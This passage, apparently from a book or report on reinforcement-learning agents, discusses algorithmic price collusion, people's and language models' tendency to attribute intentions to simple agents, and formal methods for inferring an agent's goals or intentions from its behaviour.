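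Calvano and colleagues had also given trained agents new partners, but with learning switched on and exploration off. Profit gains fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then rose again as the agents adapted to each other. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit. Only a test on frozen policies can separate what the agents had learnt before the change of partner from what they learnt afterwards.

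Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that all this happens because the agents visit a narrower set of states as training goes on. At first, exploration takes the agents all over the table. As exploration fades, they spend more of their time in a few states, and only the entries for those states still reflect the partner's current behaviour. The rest of the table is largely untrained, as rarely visited cells are in any Q-table. The agent doesn't undercut, because its table gives undercutting too low a value and it never tries the plans that would correct that value.

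If this is right, adding prices should make cooperation harder, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices while keeping the training at two million steps.

| Prices on the grid | Cells in each Q-table | Average collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

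With 200 prices, each table has four times as many cells as there are training steps, so most cells can never be updated. The pairs also ended up in almost exactly the same place on the two finest grids. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is again the best price against a random rival. These agents may have learnt almost nothing about each other. Their prices are still above the Nash level, so treating a high price as a sign of strategy can be misleading. Calvano and colleagues trained their agents to convergence and found a much smaller decline, with a profit gain of 70 per cent on a grid of 100 prices. The amount of training therefore probably explains a good part of the decline here.

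### The evidence for punishment

Calvano and colleagues also found evidence that the high prices depend on strategy. Punishment can work only if agents remember past prices and care about future profits. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, prices became roughly competitive. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. The gain then rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which punishment doesn't explain. Calvano and colleagues suggest that lowering the discount factor also changes the effective speed of learning. If so, that change could also explain part of the earlier fall, but the overall pattern is what we would expect if punishment kept prices high.

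In 2023 the same four economists distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. As Chica, Guo and Lerman summarise it in *Learning to Charge More* (2026), collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the agents have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. The four economists classed their 2020 agents' collusion as genuine, citing the response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply the same terms to deterrence, which they consider genuine for the one-period cut and spurious for the best deviation.

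Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning can produce either kind. Their agents explore for a limited time and then always take the action with the highest value. If every entry in the table starts at zero, all the firms may happen to charge the same high price throughout exploration. They then keep charging it, without any punishment, because they have never tried anything else. The same process can lock in the competitive price. The proof gives a minimum probability for this outcome but doesn't show that it is typical.

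In other tables, the agents do punish their rivals. Chica and colleagues give conditions on the learnt values under which the frozen policy is a grim trigger, and show that grim triggers are credible if firms care enough about the future. A policy that charges the high price whatever the rival does is generally not an equilibrium. They also describe a 2025 proof by Bertrand and others that Q-learning can arrive at win-stay, lose-shift in a simple two-action game. The proof assumes that both players share one Q-table and that its starting values are high.

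Applied studies also continue to report punishment. Tai simulated Q-learning agents in reverse auctions, where sellers bid for a contract and the lowest price wins. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and Tai concludes that their policies suggest they sustain collusion by punishing deviations. Neither the theory nor the audit implies that tests on frozen agents would give the same result in every market, so each market has to be tested separately.

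### How far the audit reaches

The audit covers lookup-table agents in one simulated market, with one demand formula, one discount factor and, for the main tests, one grid of prices. Larger agents based on neural networks could respond to rivals more systematically, since what they learn in one state also affects their actions in similar states. Most of the tests could be applied to them unchanged, but not the argument about attractors, because it relies on a finite list of states.

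Both sides of this dispute accept that the agents' prices are high. The average index of 0.67 in the audit is close to earlier results, and customers would pay the same whether threats or incomplete learning kept prices up. But the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. If an agent had a punishment rule, a regulator could look for it in the table and prohibit it. If the high prices depend on which agents are paired, replacing one of them would lower prices, although Calvano and colleagues' rematched agents regained much of their profit after a few tens of thousands of periods.

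## Why do people and language models see intentions in simple agents?

When people see one price fall right after another, they readily say that one agent is "punishing" the other, although that word is disputed in the work on pricing agents. People describe many moving things in terms of motives, and psychologists have studied this habit since the 1940s, using objects much simpler than a Q-table.

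### Triangles, vehicles and chess computers

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film lasting about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Of the 34 students who wrote down what happened, 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student kept almost entirely to geometry, but called the large triangle "he" at the end of her description.

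A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc entered the "house" out of fear or for protection. The viewers agreed closely about the characters, but these figures don't measure how many would have seen characters without the instruction.

Heider and Simmel traced the agreement to features of the movement. Sudden impacts looked like a fight, and shapes that moved together looked like allies. But the film also had a plot, because the two psychologists had moved the shapes by hand. In their own list of scenes, the triangles fight and the large one wins. When they scrambled the plot by showing the film backwards to a third group of 44, all but two viewers still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. One wrote about a prisoner escaping execution, another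 about parents arguing over a child.

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each of two wheels. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Braitenberg noted that an observer would call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, although they differ only in their wiring. He also argued that people who try to infer a mechanism from its behaviour tend to overestimate its complexity.

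Programmers can mislead themselves about a program even when they know how it works. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics", names that imply a piece of code has an ability nobody has shown it to have. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*, a glossary entry on the term, gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. McDermott suggested calling such a routine something like G0034 and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

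The philosopher Daniel Dennett regarded the same habit as a useful strategy. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics, while one taking the design stance assumes that the system works as its makers intended. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would rationally serve those goals. One of his examples was a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its design. Its opponent can still expect it to choose a good move.

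### What observers infer from a learning agent

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked people what they inferred from watching reinforcement learning. In a first study, nine people watched videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a grid of ice and holes, and described the learning process aloud. Of their 264 statements, 23 were about goals, 36 about knowledge, 50 about how the agent made decisions and 18 about how it learnt. One person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though the reward didn't mention safety. (An agent that falls into a hole never collects the reward for reaching the exit, so the behaviour may well have looked careful.)

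In the first study, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the software drew the agent as an elf. For the second study, they replaced the elf with a plain robot icon and the grid with a room to clean. They also added a robot arm that used neural networks to learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Each of 34 people watched six clips and answered four open questions about each clip, covering the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. This produced 816 responses, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements.

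Some accounts were very detailed. One observer thought the robot had split the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left to learn where the obstacles were. The cleaning robot's Q-table has no quadrants. Observers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases.

However, the second study can't show how often people would mention goals unprompted. The questionnaire asked "What goals do you think the robot has?", and the participants had already read a briefing on the robot's objectives and rewards. An answer such as "find the dirt and clean it" may just repeat the briefing. The first study is better evidence, and goals made up only 9 per cent of the statements there. Some people in the second study still answered that the robot had no goal or wasn't making decisions.

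People also made the opposite mistake and saw too little in an agent. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined the 816 responses for misunderstandings that could affect how people teach a robot. They report that observers often mistook exploration for randomness or aimlessness, or decided that the robot wasn't learning. Observers also overlooked gradual improvement, and some thought the robot had its priorities wrong. The paper gives quotations to illustrate these misunderstandings but doesn't count how often each occurred.

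Some of the supposed misunderstandings are partly correct. One observer wrote that the robot seemed to make its decisions randomly, and exploratory moves in Q-learning usually are random. Another thought it was "just kinda doing stuff until something works", which fairly describes trial and error. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the robot learns nothing from random moves. The videos also made learning hard to see. In the cleaning task, they showed policies saved every 500 training episodes, so hundreds of unseen attempts could separate one attempt on screen from the next. One observer saw an error in the robot's third attempt and concluded that it had gained knowledge and then lost it.

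Hilpert and colleagues propose to correct these impressions with a signal they call "Insight", which they compare to a human "Aha!" moment. The signal is the average size, over the last few steps, of the gap between the agent's new and old estimates of an action's value. They tested it in simulation, which leaves open whether it would help human teachers. "Insight" is also too strong a name for this formula, because if rewards vary at random, the gaps never disappear and the signal stays high after the agent has nothing left to learn.

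### Goals and fears in StarCraft II

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports similar accounts from people who had to work with an agent. The participants had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In a small version of the game, they defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to a neural-network agent.

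Participants explained simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy, in terms of goals, beliefs and tactics. One participant said the agent would "take off and go for the biggest guy" and that he then had to bail it out. Somebody also said the agent was scared of the big enemies. Druce and colleagues had deliberately made the agent fail in about a third of the attack waves. When it failed, its marines stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy, which frightened soldiers would be unlikely to do.

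The real triggers for these failures were arbitrary, such as an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map combined with an odd number of marines. Some participants understood the correct explanation and still rejected it, because no human would fail that way. The paper doesn't report how many people did this, so it shows that such beliefs occur and can persist, but not how common they are.

The researchers had earlier overestimated one of their own agents. They trained a large network to play the Atari game Amidar and saw it turn into a side street just before meeting an enemy, apparently to dodge it. When they removed the enemies or changed the board slightly, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good actions for familiar situations and had no general rule for avoiding enemies.

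### Words that add a motive

Nothing moves in a decision table, but the words people use to describe it can also make the agent seem to have intentions. Three examples from published and invented agents show how much intention a single word can suggest.

| Word | What the table or record shows | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| hoards | the battery agent buys more often when its charge is high | it is saving charge for later |
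| cautious | the delivery robot carries one box at a time | it is avoiding a risk |
| prefers | the hospital agent recommends intubation more often than doctors do | it would still do so if it could choose other treatments |

All three additions are doubtful or false. The battery agent ignores its charge, the robot's published rewards don't penalise a second box, and the hospital agent stopped overusing intubation once it had other treatments to recommend. Each addition is a claim about situations that the table doesn't cover. For example, "hoards" implies that the agent would hold on to its charge even if the price rose, but the column of averages doesn't show how the agent would respond to a change in price.

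"Prefers" also has a harmless technical meaning, as when an investigator writes that a robot prefers east because the entry for east is 7.8 and the next largest is 5.1. Anybody can check those numbers. The word can mislead when it describes a frequency, because an agent that goes east in 80 per cent of recorded steps may have met mostly states in which east was the only sensible move.

Row headings can also suggest motives. A row of low doses headed "sickest patients" looks like a decision to give up on them, but if the heading is "SOFA score above 15", readers are more likely to ask how many such patients the agent learned from. An investigator can apply McDermott's remedy here too, by replacing the headings with neutral codes and writing "when x₁ is above 15, the agent usually chooses action 0". If the row no longer seems to show a motive, that impression probably came mostly from the headings.

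Some AI safety researchers prefer to call a trained system a "policy" rather than an "agent", because "agent" suggests that the system plans towards a goal, which the rule it learnt may or may not involve. Reinforcement-learning researchers adopted the term "agent" long before today's neural networks, so its popularity isn't evidence about how those networks work. The same AI safety researchers would also replace "reward" with "reinforcement", because "reward" suggests something the system enjoys and seeks.

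The case against replacing "agent" is mainly practical. The word is the standard textbook term, and a writer can keep it and add that an agent need not plan. "Policy" can be unclear too. In the game-playing program AlphaZero, the "policy network" is only one component, and the program also searches through possible moves before choosing one. "Reinforcement" can also confuse readers, because psychologists use "negative reinforcement" for the removal of something unpleasant, which is a kind of reward.

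### When intentional language helps

Describing an agent's intentions can take very few words. With two patches of dirt, the cleaning robot's grid of 64 squares gives 256 states. "It cleans both patches and then goes to the exit" is much shorter than 256 table entries, and for a well-trained robot it predicts most moves on the usual routes. Heider and Simmel said they used words such as "fight" in their description of the film because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow.

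A stronger defence is that ordinary users have no workable alternative. They can't read a robot's code, and they have to decide quickly whether it is about to move into their path. On this view, people may treat a machine as if it had intentions without believing it has a mind, provided they know what kind of machine it is.

This argument is persuasive when someone shares a corridor with a complicated robot, but less so when the agent is simple and its policy is available, because Dennett's chess example depended on a program too complex to predict in any other way. The StarCraft participants also show that lay users can sometimes manage without attributing intentions to an agent. After seeing explanations that named the actual triggers, they understood the agent better and scored higher. If an enemy in a certain quarter of the map made the agent fail, they used their own marines to lure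 the enemy away, a tactic nobody could have derived from the idea that the agent was scared.

The intentional stance also assumes that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its goal. An observer who knows the task works out what a sensible agent would do and expects this one to do the same. This works for a well-trained agent in familiar states, but works badly in states the agent rarely met in training, where its table entry may be a tie or an initial value. It also doesn't help diagnose a fault that no sensible agent would have. Describing the agent's goals is therefore a reasonable shorthand for what it usually does, but an engineer or regulator who needs to know what it would do after a change has to check.

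### Language models as narrators

Researchers now use language models to turn records of behaviour into prose, and these models have learnt from text in which nearly everyone who acts has a reason. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to limit what the model can make up. They first fit a decision tree to the agent's actions. To explain one action, they follow the tree from root to leaf and list the few conditions along that path, such as whether a room has been explored or contains rubble. A template puts the list into words. The language model then writes a paragraph from these words, a description of the environment and some sample explanations.

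They tested the system on a simulated rescue mission with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Both agents followed scripts, so the researchers knew the correct explanation. Under the "rescue" script, the agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them. Under "search", they explored every room first, and under "fixed", they ignored everything and repeated a set pattern of moves. The table gives the share of GPT-4's explanations that identified the right strategy. The first two rows cover only ambiguous states, where rescue and search would lead to the same next move.

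| Script | With the tree's conditions | With recorded states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 generally assumed that the pair were trying to rescue people. It was often right when they were, but it had no information about how they behaved when it scored the 70 per cent in the last column. Each figure in the first two rows is based on only 20 explanations, but a fall from 60 or 70 per cent to zero is too large to be due to chance.

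Given the recorded states and actions of the agent that followed a fixed script, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in 65 per cent of cases because it picked up the north–south pattern, but it never gave the right reason for the move. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying explanation of the agent's motives is true.

### Invented facts and satisfied readers

Zhang and colleagues also read GPT-4's explanations by hand and counted the hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Explanations based on the tree contained far fewer hallucinations than the others. Explanations based on recorded states and actions sometimes contained more than those written without any record, apparently because a model makes fewer definite claims when it has no information about the agent's behaviour. The hallucination rate did not correlate significantly with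 how well GPT-4 predicted the next action.

In a further study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and marked anything they thought was false or illogical. With tree-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher than with no explanation, an explanation based on recorded states and actions, or the tree's conditions in template form. But when participants compared explanations directly, they liked those based on recorded states and actions about as much as the tree-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said they still valued it because it could have been true of a different agent.

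Invented facts made no significant difference to which explanation participants found more helpful, except when one of the two was the plain template. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, because the passages participants marked had no significant relationship to the real errors. But the data are too imprecise to settle this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had no ability to spot errors or a fairly good one.

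*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise whole policies. It records 50 episodes, translates each observation and action into words, and asks GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's general behaviour. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. They then judged the points in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries that they hadn't made themselves. With partial matches counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students supported 82 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's points.

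None of the three experts who assessed one summary accepted its claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in adjacent squares. Other claims are harder to judge from a video. Summaries described an agent that steers around lava as "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards" and one that opens a red door before a blue one as "optimizing reward accumulation". An expert who has seen the agent avoid the lava will probably accept the first description, though the video shows only the avoidance. A language model and human observers may therefore agree because they describe the behaviour in the same way, including the same unsupported motives.

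Of 192 ordinary users, 75.5 per cent preferred the text summaries to a video of selected moments, and some said the text explained why the agent made odd turns. But when users had to identify the agent a summary described, readers of the text and viewers of the video did not differ significantly in accuracy on any of the three questions. The readers were still more confident in their answers about the short-sighted agent.

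### Can a language model predict the next action?

Prediction is a stricter test than readability, because a prediction can be checked against the agent's real action. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three language models a short history of an agent's states, actions and rewards and asked for its next action. The test covered seven control tasks with about 2,000 queries. On MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the models were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. They did worse on tasks with more variables or more possible actions. A longer history helped at first, but eventually stopped helping and sometimes reduced accuracy.

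A description of the task also improved the predictions, so suggestive names carry information. "Car" and "hill" help a model trained on text about momentum to predict what a competent driver would do. But such words can also mislead. In the rescue experiment, when GPT-4 was not given the tree's conditions, it often interpreted the pair's other actions as a rescue, probably because the task description mentioned victims and rubble.

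Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, the models in this test, are far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the comparison with a human reviewer is still useful. For 50 MountainCar steps, the models had to judge whether a proposed action was the right next move. GPT-3.5's judgements matched what the agent did 67 per cent of the time, but the human reviewer accepted only 60 per cent of those judgements. Lu and colleagues explain that the agent occasionally acted illogically, and the reviewer marked those actions as wrong. A person or model that expects the agent to act sensibly will mispredict such actions, however reasonable the explanation sounds.

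## Can an agent's goal be established from its actions?

To predict an agent's next move by asking what a sensible agent would do, an observer has to assume a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in a 2000 paper, instead tries to infer the goal by calculating a reward that the agent's policy maximises. But many rewards fit the same policy, so this doesn't establish which one is the agent's goal. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal.

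### One policy, two opposite purposes

Different nonzero reward functions can also share an optimal policy. The agent from the Q-learning example partied when healthy and relaxed when sick. Suppose partying always leaves it sick, relaxing always leaves it healthy, and the discount factor is 0.8. Under the frozen policy, the agent then alternates between partying and relaxing forever.

One possible reward, the party reward, is 10 for partying when healthy and 0 for anything else. Another, the rest reward, is 10 for relaxing when sick and 0 for anything else. The table gives the discounted return for each action if the agent follows its usual policy afterwards.

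| State | Action | Party reward | Rest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | party (the policy's choice) | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| healthy | relax | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| sick | relax (the policy's choice) | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| sick | party | 17.8 | 22.2 |

The policy's choice is the better one in both states under either reward. If the reward is for partying, the agent rests in order to party again, and if it is for resting, the agent parties in order to have something to recover from. Watching the frozen policy for longer would not show which account is right, because its actions would be the same either way.

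### Bad planners and simple explanations

The two accounts at least assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without that assumption, in a paper known for its argument about Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. They treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into actions. At least three kinds of pair produce the party-and-rest policy:

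| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| chooses the plan with the largest total | +10 for partying when healthy |
| chooses the plan with the smallest total | −10 for partying when healthy |
| ignores the reward and follows a fixed list | anything, including zero |

The middle row describes an agent that hates parties and is as bad as possible at avoiding them. This description is only slightly longer than the one above it, absurd as it sounds, because the two differ only by a reversed sign in two places. Choosing the simplest description can even lead to the wrong pair. If an agent has a goal but plans badly, a correct description must include both the goal and the flaws in its planning, whereas "follows this list" needs only the list.

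*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, an online post about this result, adds that even someone who knew an agent's entire algorithm could not separate its goal from its degree of rationality. The post says people can understand one another's goals because they share a mental faculty for interpreting motives, which also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. A commenter objected that people could learn what "wants" means from examples, as a new factory worker learns what a colleague means when she says a machine is "flooping". The reply was that a goal is an interpretation, and that two very different interpretations can fit all the physical facts.

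The commenter gives a plausible account of how people learn to use the word. It may be enough for everyday talk about people, where nearly everyone agrees on many cases, but there is no comparable set of agreed cases for a table of 225 prices.

### What other evidence can separate rewards

A policy that makes mistakes can reveal more about an agent's goal than a perfect one. Suppose the agent sometimes takes the worse action, but less often when doing so loses more reward. With the party reward, a mistake loses 5.6 when the agent is healthy and 4.4 when it is sick, so it should make more mistakes when sick. With the rest reward, the losses are reversed, so it should make more mistakes when healthy. This method works only if the investigator knows how the agent's mistakes depend on the size of the loss, and it can't be used on a frozen greedy policy, which makes no such mistakes.

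The Q-table contains more information still. If its values have converged and the investigator knows the rules of the environment, she can solve the update formula for the reward:

r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

This gives 27.8 − 0.8 × 22.2 = 10 for partying when healthy under the party reward. The frozen policy no longer contains the numbers needed for this calculation.

Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable given various kinds of evidence. One ambiguity remains even if we know how the agent ranks all the plans available from each state. For example, we can change the party reward by subtracting 10 from every step that ends in the sick state and adding 12.5 to every step that begins there. Partying when healthy now earns 0, and relaxing when sick earns 12.5. Because a reward of 12.5 one step later is worth 10 now, the subtraction and the addition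 cancel. Any plan that starts from the healthy state has the same total as before, and any plan that starts from the sick state gains 12.5. We therefore can't tell from the agent's ranking of plans whether it is rewarded for the party or for the recovery. The general form of this change, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ (phi) is any number assigned to each state. Here Φ is −12.5 for sick and 0 for healthy.

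### Coins at the end of the level

Knowing an agent's reward, as the people who trained it do, doesn't settle what the agent will pursue in new conditions. The standard example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe experiments that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. In training, the agent started at the left end of each level and the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it could still deal with the game's obstacles. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

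Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what its reward was meant to encourage. In the original levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" require the same moves and earn the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal during training.

The CoinRun agent was a neural network, and the same ambiguity takes a different form in a lookup table. Suppose a robot is trained in a corridor of ten squares, with a coin always at the right-hand end. If its state is only its own position, it can't respond to a moved coin. If the state also includes the coin's position, the rows for other coin positions are untrained, so the robot's moves there are arbitrary. A network is more likely to continue a recognisable pattern of behaviour in new conditions, which looks more purposeful even though the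 network has had no more training in them than the table.

### Would another action do as well?

Several researchers have tried to make "the agent intends X" a testable claim. Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome of its action when some other action would be just as good for the agent if it guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

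The definition separates aims from side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. In that case, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make another choice as good.

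The test gives different results for the party-and-rest agent under the two rewards. Suppose that partying when sick would also cure the agent, just this once. With the party reward, partying would then be worth 0.8 × 27.8 = 22.2, the same as relaxing, so the agent relaxes intending to recover. With the rest reward, partying would be worth only 17.8, against 27.8 for relaxing, so the agent does not intend to recover. The definition gives a clear result once we know the agent's reward and its beliefs about its world, but for most agents the reward is what is in dispute.

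Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome. When they applied the test to CoinRun, the original agent kept running to the end of the level with the coin right in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained on varied levels took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so it did intend to get it. However, placing the coin in front of the agent makes it easy to get but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter test would credit the agent with the coin from the start and check whether it still went to where coins usually are.

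The behavioural version matches the original definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. A frozen policy falls far short of this because it can't respond to a guarantee that isn't visible in the state. If a cure were guaranteed whatever the agent did, the frozen agent would still relax when sick, under either reward. Retraining the agent with the cure in place would be a better test, but under the party reward, relaxing and partying when sick would then be equally good, so the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

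Ward and colleagues give an example in which the behavioural test may fail. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive and triggered a refusal. Any intervention that changes what an agent observes, even a much simpler agent, can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the intention being tested.

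### Between the best and the worst policy

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure intention by comparing the agent with every other policy it could have had. Suppose an autonomous car hits a pedestrian. From a given state, let P be the probability of a collision under the car's policy, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. They define two quantities:

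intention-quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

If a car hits the pedestrian with probability 0.7, and the possible probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, its intention-quotient is 0.75 and its scope is 0.8. The scope matters because on sheet ice even the best driver might be unable to avoid the collision, and the quotient would then mean little.

In their case study, a parked truck blocks the car's view of a pedestrian crossing and the road is slippery. They average the quotient and the scope over the states leading up to the collision, and count the result as evidence of intention if the quotient is at least 0.75 and the scope is at least 0.5. The recorded collision has a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so it is inconclusive. They then generate similar collisions in which the truck may be absent, the road more or less slippery, and the pedestrian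 more or less cautious. Results for three different cars follow.

| Car | Collisions examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

Varying the circumstances was worthwhile because the three cars were hard to tell apart in the original collision. The investigator needs an accurate model of the environment, which here has about 120,000 states, and must know the car's action in each relevant state. She doesn't need to know the car's reward. She also has to choose the thresholds and decide which policies to compare. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, since such cars would make ordinary driving look dangerous.

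The method can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. Bob's fire is as effective as any policy could be at destroying Alice's car, so he scores 1 on both measures for that event. Similarly, a car built to arrive as early as possible, with no regard for pedestrians, could have a high quotient for collisions. Most people wouldn't call this intending to hit someone, though such recklessness may matter just as much to a court. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because the method has no access to the agent's beliefs.

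### How well does a goal predict the actions?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), begins with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that scores outcomes. From this they derive a range of imaginary agents, from one that acts at random to one that pursues the goal perfectly. For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of a). The number β sets how competent it is, and β = 0 means random choice. MEG uses whichever β predicts the real agent best:

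MEG = average log-probability of the agent's actions under the best β − average log-probability under random guessing

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. One that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, though multiplying by a sign would correct this.

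MEG measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal, but it doesn't identify which goal the agent has. The party-and-rest policy is the only optimal policy under either the party reward or the rest reward, so both rewards get the maximum score.

The best-fitting goal also need not be the reward the agent was trained on. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. For a policy that made a random move 10 per cent of the time, MEG was 2.4 with the environment's own reward and 26.1 with a utility function that a neural network fitted to the behaviour. One likely reason is that the imaginary agents rarely make serious mistakes, whereas this policy was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The true reward combined with the wrong model of mistakes therefore predicted the policy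 badly, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

In another test, the goal was extended from one square to four, and the policy was trained to be optimal each time. With the true reward, MEG fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the task is easier. With fitted utility functions, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like a policy trained to reach only those.

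To calculate MEG, an investigator must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. She must also choose which variables the goal can involve. If she includes the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since each can count as pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does. If she leaves out the variable the agent is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also depends on which states the agent visits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their opening move can get very different scores if that move leads them to spend their time in different states.

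### Sampled rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing one candidate goal by considering many random ones. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One draws a reward at random and finds a policy that is optimal for it, and the other draws the policy itself at random. Their measure is

G = probability of the policy under random rewards / probability of the policy under random choice

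A policy with G above 1 is optimal for more reward functions than a typical random policy. The healthy-or-sick world has only four deterministic policies, so we can calculate G exactly. If we choose one at random, each has a probability of 25 per cent. We assume that the reward for each action in each state is an independent random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely.

| Policy | Share of rewards for which it is optimal | G |
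|---|---|---|
| always relax | 32.6% | 1.30 |
| always party | 32.6% | 1.30 |
| party when healthy, relax when sick | 29.1% | 1.16 |
| relax when healthy, party when sick | 5.7% | 0.23 |

The policy in the bottom row keeps the agent in whichever state it starts in. This is rarely optimal because one state usually offers a better reward for staying, so it is worth moving there. The other three policies are hard to tell apart, and G does not show the goal of any of them.

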